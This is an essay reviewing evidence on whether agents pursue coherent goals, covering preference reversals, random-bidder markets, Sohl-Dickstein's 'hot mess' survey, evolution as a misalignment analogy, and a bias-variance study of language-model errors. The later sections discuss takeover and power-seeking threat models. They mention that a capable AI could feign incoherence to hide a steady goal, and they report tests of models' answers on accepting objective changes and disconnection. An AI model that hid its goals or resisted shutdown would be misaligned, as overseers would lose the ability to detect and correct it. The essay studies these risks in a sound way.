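A less drastic explanation is that people have stable preferences but make mistakes. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* notes that the opposite reversal, in which people choose the riskier bet but price the safer one higher, is far less common. Random error can produce this imbalance, even if everyone is equally prone to it, when more people prefer the safer bet. Suppose 80 people out of 100 prefer the safer bet and 20 prefer the riskier one. All of them choose the bet they prefer, but 30 per cent of each group make a pricing mistake big enough to put the two bets in the wrong order. The common reversal then occurs 24 times and the opposite one only 6 times.

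Random error alone shouldn't put the prices in the wrong order more than half the time. If most of the people who choose the safer bet also put a higher price on the riskier one, they are probably valuing the bets differently in the two tasks. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed the existing data and found that the results depended heavily on how the experimenters paid people. When the payment scheme gave participants a reason to state their true prices, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted the data as well as any model could.

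### Taking money from people who contradict themselves

The coherence argument also predicts that people will stop contradicting themselves once they lose something by it. Experimenters have tested this by acting as the trader. In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) studied what happens when someone exploits the reversals for profit. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) found that the reversals subsided when the task was simpler or more like a market.

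Repeated auctions have a similar effect even when nobody tries to exploit the bidders. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people reversed their preferences in the first round as they did elsewhere. After five rounds, their bids generally agreed with their choices, and the common reversal was no more frequent than the opposite one. Repetition alone was not enough, since people who repeatedly priced bets without rival bidders didn't show the same change.

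This is the best experimental support for the weaker version of the coherence argument, in which agents eliminate the losses they actually encounter. But the experimenters made eliminating them unusually easy, because they could repeat the same loss until the participant understood it. A participant may also learn only not to name a high price for the riskier bet in this laboratory, and go on making similar mistakes elsewhere.

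People can also become consistent without losing money. In a version of Grether and Plott's experiment, the reversals effectively disappeared when participants first watched a series of bets being played out. The participants may just have misjudged what a small chance of a large prize was worth until they saw how rarely it paid. They probably had not discovered a conflict between their preferences and resolved it.

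### Prices that begin with a random number

Someone can learn to give consistent answers without having a settled goal. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argue that people often don't know what a thing is worth to them until they have to name a price. On this account, people choose their first answer for more or less accidental reasons and then make later answers agree with it.

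In the first of their experiments, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They said whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. Their answers could commit them to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the others. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

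An economist could draw a sensible demand curve from these prices. Each student was willing to pay more for the better product, as someone with a fixed goal would be. But if the students had been assigned different numbers, the economist would have drawn a different curve and inferred different values.

The students may have been unsure about the quality of products they hadn't tried. Ariely and colleagues therefore switched to an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which people could sample in full, and paid them to listen to it. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of noise, three times each. The computer drew a random price, and if it was higher than the participant's, the participant heard the noise and received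 the drawn price. This gave people no reason to name a price above or below their true minimum.

Participants who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, in similar proportions. Across all participants, the average prices for the three noise lengths, from shortest to longest, were about 28, 49 and 66 cents. The gap between the groups didn't close over the nine trials, although by the end many participants had heard the noise several times.

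A version with longer noises shows how a first answer constrains later ones. Ninety students priced 100, 300 and 600 seconds of noise, some starting with the shortest and some with the longest:

| Noise | Average price when it came first | Average price when it came last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600 seconds | $5.16 | $7.15 |

To be consistent, students who began with the short noise had to ask for more money as the noise got longer, and those who began with the long one had to ask for less as it got shorter. Both groups did so, but the amounts they asked for the same ten minutes of noise differed by about $2.

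When the students ranked the noise among other small annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk, neither their social security numbers nor the order of the noises affected where they put it. They seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how unpleasant the noise was, but not of how many dollars that was worth.

Market competition didn't correct the prices. In another experiment, groups of six to eight students bid against one another for the chance to be paid to listen to the noises. Groups whose members had first considered 10 cents received an average of 8 cents per noise, while those who had first considered a dollar received 59 cents. Bids moved closer together within each group, but the groups didn't move towards a common price. This is a reason to be careful about the auctions that removed preference reversals, because an auction can make each person's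 choices more consistent and bring different people's bids together without bringing them closer to a value they held beforehand.

Later attempts to repeat these experiments have found weaker effects, so the threefold difference in keyboard prices is not a good guide to how suggestible people usually are. Even if the effect is small, Ariely and colleagues are right that a person who remembered every earlier choice and accepted that preferences should be transitive would never violate transitivity, whatever had determined the first choice. An agent can become consistent by treating its past decisions as precedents. Anyone who knows those precedents can then predict its behavior, but an outsider who looks only for contradictions will not discover that its first choice was arbitrary.

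This favours the third answer, that agents act as if they had a goal. We can use the as-if objective to predict the student's next price for wine. But it is little help in predicting what the same student would have paid after seeing another number, and it doesn't extend far beyond the series of choices that created it.

### Shoppers who choose at random

Each person in the experiments on noise tried to be consistent. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a crowd can respond sensibly to prices even if nobody in it is trying to choose consistently.

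Suppose each shopper has 120 to spend on bread and other goods, and picks a point on the budget line at random. When a loaf costs 1, every amount from 0 to 120 loaves is equally likely, so the average is 60. If the price rises to 2, nobody can buy more than 60 loaves and the average falls to 30. Bread sales halve, as a textbook might predict, because the higher price removes some of the baskets shoppers could have picked, even though no shopper wanted to save money or noticed that the price had changed.

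The crowd's average purchases even fit a familiar utility function. A shopper who maximizes the number of loaves multiplied by the amount of other goods always spends half the money on bread, and so buys 60 loaves at a price of 1, 30 at a price of 2 and 20 at a price of 3. With a thousand random shoppers, the average at a price of 1 will nearly always be within three or four loaves of 60. The crowd's averages would score close to 1 on the consistency test, but each shopper tested alone would do about as badly as the random choosers that Choi and colleagues simulated.

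The difference shows when the shoppers are offered a new kind of choice. Suppose a shopper with 100 loaves and 20 units of other goods can exchange them for 60 of each. The imaginary shopper would accept, because 60 × 60 is 3,600 and 100 × 20 is only 2,000. If the real shoppers also decide at random here, only half of them will accept. The as-if objective predicts how the crowd responds to prices because the budget line determines that response, and it fails when the budget line no longer matters.

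*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) quotes Becker's conclusion that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". A regular response to incentives is therefore weak evidence of a goal. If the port system uses fewer cranes whenever electricity is expensive, it may be trying to save money, or it may be choosing at random within a fixed electricity budget.

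### Markets of random bidders

Becker's shoppers only buy things at prices someone else has set. In the early 1990s, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked whether traders who act at random could also produce sensible trades with one another. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the idea came from a class on computerised trading. Six students acted as buyers and six as sellers in a double auction, in which anyone can make or accept an offer at any time. Each seller had a private cost for each unit, and each buyer a private value. In theory, supply would match demand at a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled close to that range.

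The students then wrote programs to trade in their place, and asked Sunder to write one too. He and Gode wrote a one-line strategy. A seller's program offered to sell at a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer's program offered to buy at a random price between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and didn't look for the best deal. Twelve copies of this program captured about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, about the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for an error in their software that would explain the result.

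A small example from Tubaro helps show why it wasn't an error. Five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The group can gain at most 15, when the three buyers who value a unit most trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs (24 in value less 9 in costs). If instead the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down the list, all five pairs trade but gain only 1 each, for a total of 5.

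Random bidding makes the bad arrangement unlikely. The buyer at 10 offers anything from 0 to 10 and the buyer at 2 offers anything from 0 to 2, so the first will outbid the second nine times in ten. The auction gives priority to the highest offer, so buyers with high values tend to trade early, and sellers with low costs do so for the same reason. The measure also drops little when one buyer replaces another with a similar value. If the buyer at 4 takes the place of the buyer at 6, the total gain falls from 15 to 13, which is 87 per cent of the maximum.

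No trader in this market tries to maximise the group's gains, but the market behaves almost as if someone did, which makes it perhaps the clearest case of an as-if objective. An observer who knew the costs and values could predict the total gain quite accurately but would have little idea what any program would bid next.

The order depended on the restriction on bids as well as the rules of the auction. When Gode and Sunder let the programs bid without regard to their own costs and values, efficiency was low and prices did not settle. They described the restriction as part of market discipline, like a budget. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject this description. An auctioneer can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but cannot know how much they value the goods and has no reason to stop them from overpaying. Preventing the programs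 from trading at a loss therefore built a little rationality into them.

Becker's budget line comes from outside the agent, since a shopper with 120 can't spend 130. Gode and Sunder's restriction belongs to the agent and gives it modest protection against self-defeat. Their market therefore shows that agents who avoid obvious losses can together produce a good result without any of them pursuing it, but not that agents with no sense at all can do so.

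Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random programs found the right price. The programs matched human traders in total gains, but their prices were much less steady. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for human traders. A program with simple learning, which estimates how likely others are to accept an offer and picks the offer with the best expected profit, reduced this to 1.74.

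The result also depends on a detail of the auction that Gode and Sunder described as a simplification. After every trade, their market cancelled all outstanding offers, and the remaining traders made new random ones. In *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011) ran a similar market 500 times with 200 traders, who captured 91 per cent of the possible gains on average. When old offers were left standing until the end, so that each trader had only one chance to bid, the average fell to just under 50 per cent, and even the best run captured less than the worst run with cancellation.

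A random bidder who makes a poor offer needs another chance, and cancelling the old offers provides it. LiCalzi and colleagues found that the market could do well without cancelling every offer after each trade, as long as it cancelled them often enough. Real traders can withdraw a bad offer when they see that nobody will take it, but the market's designer has to arrange this for random traders.

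## What surveys and human history say about intelligence and coherence

A laboratory experiment covers about an hour of a person's choices, usually between sums of money. People who worry about capable agents are interested in conduct over much longer periods, such as a career, the life of a company or ten years of running a port. There is no accepted way to measure coherence over such periods, so when Sohl-Dickstein wanted evidence for his theory that more intelligent agents are less coherent, he asked other scientists for their opinions.

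### Sixty entities, ranked twice

Fourteen people took part in the 2023 survey. All knew Sohl-Dickstein, had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 entities. One listed well-known machine-learning models, one listed non-human organisms, one listed well-known people, and one listed institutions such as companies, governments and charities. Five participants, including the one who had listed the organisms, then sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and another six sorted them by coherence.

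The first set of raters answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" A note explained that this meant capability and was "explicitly not about competence", so they should try to ignore how effectively the entity used its intelligence. The second set received a single question in three versions, which Sohl-Dickstein hoped would make it less ambiguous:

- How well can we explain the entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"?
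- How well does its behaviour align "with a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"?
- How far can we say that it is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

When they ranked machine-learning models, raters were to think about the tasks people use a model for, and not about its training.

Sohl-Dickstein took sensible precautions against bias. He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis, he shuffled the list for each rater, and he never asked the same person about both intelligence and coherence. The participants chose the entities, so he couldn't pick ones that suited his theory.

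He then averaged the rankings. The more intelligent one set of raters considered an entity, the less coherent the other set tended to consider it. This held separately for living creatures (including people), organisations and machine-learning models.

But the three groups did not fall on a single line. At the same estimated intelligence, raters thought machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain the gap, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if individuals use it to survive and reproduce. Organisations were also offset from individual people, perhaps because their internal rules direct many people towards a more coherent goal than any of them could pursue alone. If so, AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make each model more powerful.

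These comparisons between groups are unreliable. At least one participant ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual, because organisations consist of people and the participant saw no other way to compare them. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong discussion of the survey, found in the data that only two of the five intelligence raters had put GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, above an oak tree.

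Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive rather than definitive, because it collects the subjective judgements of a small group of people with similar backgrounds. The participants largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings often differed greatly. The trend was larger than the standard errors of the averages, but he writes that the disagreement should make us suspicious of what the coherence question measured.

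Hägele and colleagues presented the survey again in 2026, alongside their experiments on AI models. They reversed the coherence ranking and labelled it error-incoherence, although the raters had not considered how much an entity's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

### What the raters may have been ranking

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the coherence question combines two different ideas, unity of goal and freedom from self-defeat. The first two versions of the question suggest an agent that wants something specific and well defined, while the third is about whether an agent undermines itself. A thermostat has much more unity of goal than Google, but this may show only that intelligent agents can pursue complicated, largely unrelated goals. The commenter's example of self-defeat is a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same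 commitment without ever learning to try a different approach.

If some raters judged unity of goal and others judged self-defeat, the averages could show a trend that only one group saw. Suppose three raters judge unity of goal and rank an ant 10th and a large company 50th, while three others judge self-defeat and rank both at about 30th. The ant's average rank would be about 20th and the company's about 40th.

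Raters may also have given high marks for coherence to anything simple. Lauro Langosco, a machine-learning researcher, notes in the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that we can easily describe a ball rolling downhill as minimising its potential energy. Another commenter imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever even when it is dry, so it is a poor maximiser of water. It seems more coherent than a rat only because a simpler model describes it. Our judgements also depend on what we expect of the thing we are judging. A woman who runs the heater on a cold day with the window open seems muddled to us, but a thermostat that does the same doesn't.

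Sohl-Dickstein himself raises a similar worry. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so, because they are cleverer and we understand less of what they do. Similarly, a weak chess player couldn't tell Kasparov's brilliant moves from blunders.

One commenter suggested that intelligent creatures look less coherent because we see them in more varied environments. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that amoebas live everywhere people do and in many other places, and that thermostats work both in deep-sea vents and in space probes beyond Pluto. In gwern's view, people behave in more varied ways than amoebas because complicated behaviour gives them more power over the same surroundings.

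The choice of organisations could have produced a trend by itself, because participants listed ones they had heard of. Suppose that intelligence and coherence are unrelated in a population of 100 organisations: 25 have both qualities, 25 are only intelligent, 25 are only coherent, and 25 have neither. If an organisation needs at least one of these qualities to become well known, the 25 with neither will not be listed. Half of the 50 intelligent organisations on the list are coherent, compared with all 25 of the less intelligent ones, so the two qualities appear to conflict. The same effect could explain the results on well-known people, but it is a less likely explanation for those on plants and animals.

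According to another commenter, the trend is much weaker among the humans alone. This may be because the participant who listed them was reluctant to name anyone with a reputation for stupidity, so the list ran from roughly average intelligence upwards, and a narrow range makes any trend harder to see. In a laboratory test of choices between sums of money, people with more education chose slightly more consistently, but this doesn't contradict a claim about whole lives.

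Sohl-Dickstein proposes replacing opinions with a measurement. Researchers could find the resource that limits an animal or organisation, such as food, time or money, and calculate what share of it goes to activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction, or to the organisation's mission. They would have to decide whether play counts as preparation for survival and whether fundraising counts as part of a charity's mission. They would also have to assume that they know the goal. A man who has chosen not to have children and spends his life on mathematics would score badly, however well his activities fit together.

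The survey is therefore weak evidence that more intelligent entities have less unified goals, and even weaker evidence that they defeat their own goals more often. Some of its critics still accept the trend. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* agrees that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more capable. But the commenter doubts that this kind of coherence has much to do with danger, because a young civilisation of orcas would be safer next to nematode worms than next to humans, even if the worms are more coherent.

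### A messy species with a great deal of power

Both sides use humans as evidence. Sohl-Dickstein argues that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet we pursue inconsistent goals that change over time and constantly sabotage ourselves. His critics reply that we still decide what happens to gorillas and forests.

Gwern uses a parody to argue that a powerful agent doesn't need to be more coherent than its victims to harm them, deliberately or by accident. In the parody, amoebas reassure one another that humans are unlikely to pursue any goal that is bad for amoebas, because smarter creatures are less coherent. People then kill the amoebas in vast numbers with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing. The raters placed the US Congress near the bottom of their coherence ranking, but Americans still have to obey its laws.

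Sohl-Dickstein doesn't quite claim that an incoherent AI would be safe, which is the conclusion the parody counts against. He expects incoherent systems to cause the kind of harm that industrial accidents and misinformation do, which he thinks is less likely to threaten humanity's existence. He also expects this harm to be less surprising, because incoherence should be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system with the wrong goal might cooperate until its goal and ours diverged. One critic doubts that incoherence would be so easy to recognize, because a clever enough system with a steady goal could pretend to be incoherent.

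The amount of power involved matters as much as the degree of mess. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. Suppose one agent has a total capability of 10 and applies 80 per cent of it coherently, while another has 100 and applies only 30 per cent:

| | Total capability | Share applied coherently | Effective capability |
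| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple agent | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Messy agent | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The messy agent is nearly four times as effective. Incoherence would protect us only if it grew fast enough to cancel out the growth in capability. We can't determine this from the survey, because rankings don't show how large the differences are. Gwern adds that our estimates of an agent's power may already account for its incoherence. If we judge Congress by what it has achieved, subtracting the effects of its quarrels would count them twice.

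Averaging doesn't remove the danger either. Gwern compares the problem to an insurer's. If an insurer sells 100 independent policies, and the payout on each typically varies by £1,000, its total payout will vary by about £10,000, or £100 per policy. With 10,000 policies, the variation falls to about £10 per policy, but the total varies by about £100,000. Similarly, a more powerful agent might be steadier in proportion to its size and still have worse accidents.

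Human dominance is stronger evidence about large differences in power than about small ones. An agent that wasted nine-tenths of its capability would still be a hundred times as strong as its rival if it started with a thousandfold advantage, but only a fifth as strong if it started with a twofold one. People have an enormous advantage over amoebas, but the first AI systems to rival human organisations might have only a slight advantage over them, so the systems' incoherence could decide the outcome.

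Langosco recommends asking how much influence a system has over its surroundings. Helicopters and roads would hardly ever appear in a world where nobody was trying to build them, so people must be good at achieving particular outcomes, even if they have no single overall goal. A system that is good enough at achieving outcomes we didn't choose is dangerous whether or not it is coherent.

Another critic of the survey asks us to imagine giving a random person, or Congress, the power to achieve almost anything. Neither is very coherent, but the critic expects both would pursue the means Bostrom lists, such as resources and their own survival. This is plausible for Congress. Its members disagree about what the government should do, but almost anything they want it to do requires taxes. They could agree to collect the money first and argue later about how to spend it, as the port system's two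 subagents might.

However, neither example is an agent with an arbitrary goal. A random person belongs to a species that evolved to fear death and care about status, and members of Congress have spent years competing for power. The examples show that an agent with conflicting aims can still seek power, but they don't answer Gallow's objection that an agent with randomly chosen desires might have no interest in staying alive.

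Kokotajlo disagrees that most work on AI risk assumes AI systems will be less messy than humans. In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he says he is planning for systems that are about as messy as people, at least at first, and that using them to get through the most dangerous period would be a great achievement. He also suggests replacing "intelligence" in the classic arguments with "general competence", defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence. With that change, the survey doesn't undermine the arguments, because developers train systems to get things done, and incoherent systems will struggle to compete with coherent ones.

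This is a good reply, but it changes what the arguments have to show. If competence can come from high intelligence and moderate coherence, a very competent system needn't have a single steady goal. Human dominance over other species supports the same conclusion. It came about through farms, armies, markets and laboratories, whose members often worked against one another. No person or institution planned the whole of it, and much of the harm to other species was a side effect.

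### Do people become coherent by becoming capable?

One sceptic on LessWrong argues that people pursue capability and coherence in quite different ways. In the sceptic's account, people who want to be more capable try to earn money, make friends with the powerful and study useful subjects, while those who want to be more coherent go on long walks to reflect on what they have really wanted, take psychedelic mushrooms, or try something very different to see whether they like it. If capable agents tend to become coherent, we might instead expect ambitious people to work on both at once.

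The sceptic thinks this is because capability mostly requires knowledge of the world, while coherence requires people to understand and change themselves. Time is limited, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. People who seek complete inner coherence can also spend a lifetime on it and may accomplish little else.

The way people learn makes the search harder. Children pick up many tangled habits and impulses long before they can examine them. By the time they can ask why they behave as they do, they already depend on those habits and impulses to get through the day. Language models learn in a similar way, first from enormous amounts of human writing and then from further training, so the sceptic doubts that training them to be capable will make them coherent.

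One answer is that the sceptic has picked the wrong activities. People who are good at getting things done seldom undermine their own efforts, especially when they have a clear aim such as making money. This is persuasive as a claim about self-defeating behaviour, but the sceptic was mainly discussing whether people have a single goal, and people can pursue several goals without wasting anything.

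Another commenter points out that start-up founders in San Francisco, who are among the most ambitious people in the world, are obsessed with meditation and psychedelics. The sceptic replies that the founders may have become capable first and taken up self-examination because they enjoyed it. People who seek inner harmony to become powerful don't seem to get much power from it. But this is hard to interpret, because people who work hard at becoming coherent may have started with more inner conflict than most. Similarly, people who see a physiotherapist have worse backs than people who don't, but that doesn't mean physiotherapy harms them.

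Smaller repairs to behavior support the coherence argument better. During the day, one commenter thought it was stupid to waste time on social media in bed, but he knew he would do it if he had his phone there, so he started leaving it outside his room. He had noticed a recurring loss and found an easy way to stop it, without having to discover his deepest values or settle every conflict in his life. People in the repeated auctions behaved in much the same way, as the weaker version of the coherence argument predicts.

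The same commenter compares an incoherent mind to a robot operated by two ferrets, one of which wants bagels while the other wants to argue online. If the first sells the robot's phone to buy three bagels, and the second drops a box of a hundred bagels to type, both end up with less than they could have had by cooperating. The commenter expects them to unite and act as if they had a single goal combining bagels and arguments. But the ferrets could also stop sabotaging each other by taking turns with the robot, without settling how much each should get. That would remove most of the waste, but to an outsider the robot would still seem to want bagels in the morning and arguments in the afternoon.

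People can also be very coherent for a limited time. Someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand may do nothing else for twenty minutes. A defender of the coherence argument takes this as proof that an incoherent mind can contain a coherent part, and asks why that part couldn't come to direct the whole mind. The sceptic accepts that it could, but asks why we should expect this unless training aims for it, given that the ability to do long multiplication doesn't come to direct most people's lives.

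Sohl-Dickstein thinks people may make themselves more coherent by founding organisations with a mission, and that sufficiently intelligent AI systems may also find a way to make themselves more coherent. He suggests watching for AI systems that become more coherent as they become more intelligent, which he would take as a warning that the more frightening kind of misalignment had become more likely.

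### Contraception and the goal that evolution never gave us

Human history also provides a test of as-if objectives. Natural selection favours inherited traits that lead to more copies of the genes behind them. Inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, the number of copies of its genes that an individual passes on through its own children and the relatives it helps. An observer could have predicted much of what our ancestors did by assuming that they wanted to maximise this number. They searched for food, competed for partners and protected their children, although they knew nothing about genes.

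An agent that really wanted to spread its genes would rarely have a use for contraception, but people have adopted it eagerly because they want sex more often than they want children. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* includes the argument that people could now reason about genetic fitness directly but instead "invent condoms", and would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with a calculation. The goal of reproduction predicted their behaviour only while sex usually led to children, just as the goal of tidiness predicted the behaviour of Grace's rule-following robot only until its arm broke.

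Some AI researchers see human evolution as a warning. They argue that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, but humans did not end up trying to maximise it, so if developers optimise an AI system for human values, we shouldn't expect the system to pursue those values either. Kaj Sotala describes this argument in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, but disagrees with it.

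Jacob Cannell argues the opposite in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He says that, whatever people intend, the evolution of human intelligence has greatly increased our reproductive success. There are more than eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He also points out that we have found no evidence of earlier failures, such as intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out or the ruins of cities built by the ancestors of elephants. He would expect to find such evidence if intelligent species usually acted against their own reproductive success.

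The missing ruins are weaker evidence than they seem, because there would also be no ruins if no earlier species had become intelligent enough to build cities. In that case humans are our only example, and an unfinished one, since people have had reliable contraception for only a few generations.

Another problem with counting people is that natural selection depends on how many descendants individuals leave compared with others. Suppose 100 couples each raise four children and 100 couples each raise two, and all the children marry within their own group and have as many children as their parents did. After three generations there are 800 couples in the first group and still 100 in the second. The population is four and a half times its original size, but the smaller families have gone from half of it to a ninth. By Cannell's count the species is doing very well, even though natural selection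 is acting strongly against whatever makes people choose small families.

Grace met the same objection when she suggested in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* that humans are "weirdly aligned with natural selection" if we understand it broadly. Critics replied that she was confusing the survival of a group with the fitness of an individual. One added that her argument supports the claim that AI systems will eventually be very good at surviving, not that they will do what we trained them to do. That seems right to me, and it isn't reassuring for the people who train them.

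Sotala questions whether fitness was ever a goal that humans could have departed from. He sees it as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not as selection's goal. For example, a cold climate may favour thick fur and a warm one thin fur. Fitness measures how fast either kind is spreading, but selection doesn't always favour the same kind of animal. He even offers an alternative title to the effect that evolution suggests alignment will generalise robustly.

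Defenders of the analogy can accept much of this. A shifting target makes evolution less like training with fixed right answers, but it may make evolution more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Sohl-Dickstein notes that reinforcement learning usually has no well-defined, unchanging objective either, partly because it often trains several interacting models at once and partly because those models learn from out-of-date data.

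He also doubts that evolution optimises anything. One of his examples is runaway sexual selection, which has produced the tails of peacocks, the claws of fiddler crabs and the horns of Japanese rhinoceros beetles. If many peahens come to prefer males with long tails, those males father more chicks. Their sons tend to inherit the tail and their daughters tend to inherit their mothers' taste for it, so the next generation has longer tails and more females who want them. The tails can keep growing even when they make the birds easier to catch. Each long-tailed male has an advantage over his rivals, but the species becomes worse at surviving.

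Someone who assumed that evolution favors whatever helps a species flourish would fail to predict the peacock's tail. Someone who looked only at each male's success relative to his rivals would do better. But these individual successes don't add up to a quantity that the species as a whole increases, because one male's gain is another's loss. Similarly, AI systems that compete for customers might each act as if they wanted to win more business than their competitors, while together producing a result that none of them, and none of their developers, was trying to bring about.

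Natural selection could eventually bring human desires closer to reproduction again. Now that people can have sex without having children, those who strongly want children will tend to leave more descendants, and if that desire is partly heritable, it should spread. Developers can correct a system faster, by retraining it when its habits stop serving their purpose. They can also test it under new conditions in advance, whereas natural selection can't act on a new situation until it occurs. But developers have to notice the change before they can retrain the system, and the port's dashboard might not show it.

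## Measuring whether AI errors are systematic or erratic

Developers, unlike natural selection, can run a system on the same task repeatedly from the same starting point. If it fails in the same way thirty times, the failure has a stable cause, such as a wrong goal or a false belief. No single goal or belief explains failures that differ each time. Hägele and colleagues developed a measure based on this idea and applied it to language models from 2025.

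### Squared bias and variance

The measurement relies on the split between bias and variance, which has an exact form in statistics. Bias is the distance between the right answer and a predictor's average answer, and variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the port system has to estimate how long a ship will take to unload, and the right answer is 10 hours. If it answers 13 every time, its squared error is 9, and all of that is squared bias. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its squared error is still 9, but its average answer is right, so all of the error is variance. Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the squared error, is 0 for the system that always answers 13 and 1 for the system that alternates.

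Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and give it the same task repeatedly. Its answers vary because a language model's output is partly random. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers also vary the worked examples that come before the question in the prompt.

We can apply squared error to a four-option question by writing each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the option the model picks and a 0 for the others. A wrong answer has a squared error of 2, because two of the four numbers are off by one. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time and picks each wrong option 20 per cent of the time has an average error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.48, and the remaining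 0.72 is variance.

| Answers over many runs | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right 40%, each wrong option 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Right 90%, one wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence because, when a model can only pass or fail a test, its error-incoherence on that test equals its pass rate. If it passes 24 times out of 30, its error is 0.2, its squared bias is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, which is 80 per cent of the error. A model that is nearly always right can therefore have high error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence. They treat this as an advantage because they want to compare the kinds of errors models make,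 not how many they make.

The error-incoherence score for a whole set of tests is the total variance divided by the total error. Two models with the same pass rate can have different scores. For example, a model that always passes the same half of its tests scores 0, while a model that passes each test half the time scores 0.5.

For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues replace squared error with an error based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. They also ask the most capable models to give a probability for each option. A model that answers "25 per cent each" every time is unsure but not erratic, because its answers have no variance. The trends look similar when they use squared error.

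Lowering a model's temperature setting makes its choice of words less random, but doesn't necessarily make an agent's behaviour repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found, in 60,000 agent runs, that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variance between runs. For one model, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per cent.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models answered difficult science questions and general-knowledge questions from the benchmarks GPQA and MMLU, respectively. They also tried to fix the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

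Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples. In a check with 100 attempts per question, the overall estimates of bias and variance settled after about 30 attempts, although the estimates for single questions didn't necessarily settle.

The researchers then sorted the questions by how long each model reasoned about them on average or, on SWE-bench, by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with more reasoning or more actions for every model they tested this way. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at any given reasoning length, even though the larger ones got more questions right.

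The researchers had the models answer some of the safety questions in their own words instead of choosing from options. They used another model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how much the lists varied. They could measure only variance because these questions have no well-defined right answer. With few exceptions, the variance also grew with the length of reasoning.

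Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues picked this example because it was among the most variable, so it isn't typical. But a model with a fixed goal of staying connected would be unlikely to answer this way unless it was hiding that goal.

In an online discussion, sohaib imran called the link with task complexity "trivially obvious". The argument was that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no reason to expect them to be more misaligned on those tasks, so the share of error that comes from mistakes must rise. But this assumes that mistakes are erratic, which the experiment was meant to test. Mistakes can also be systematic, as when a model misreads a question the same way every time.

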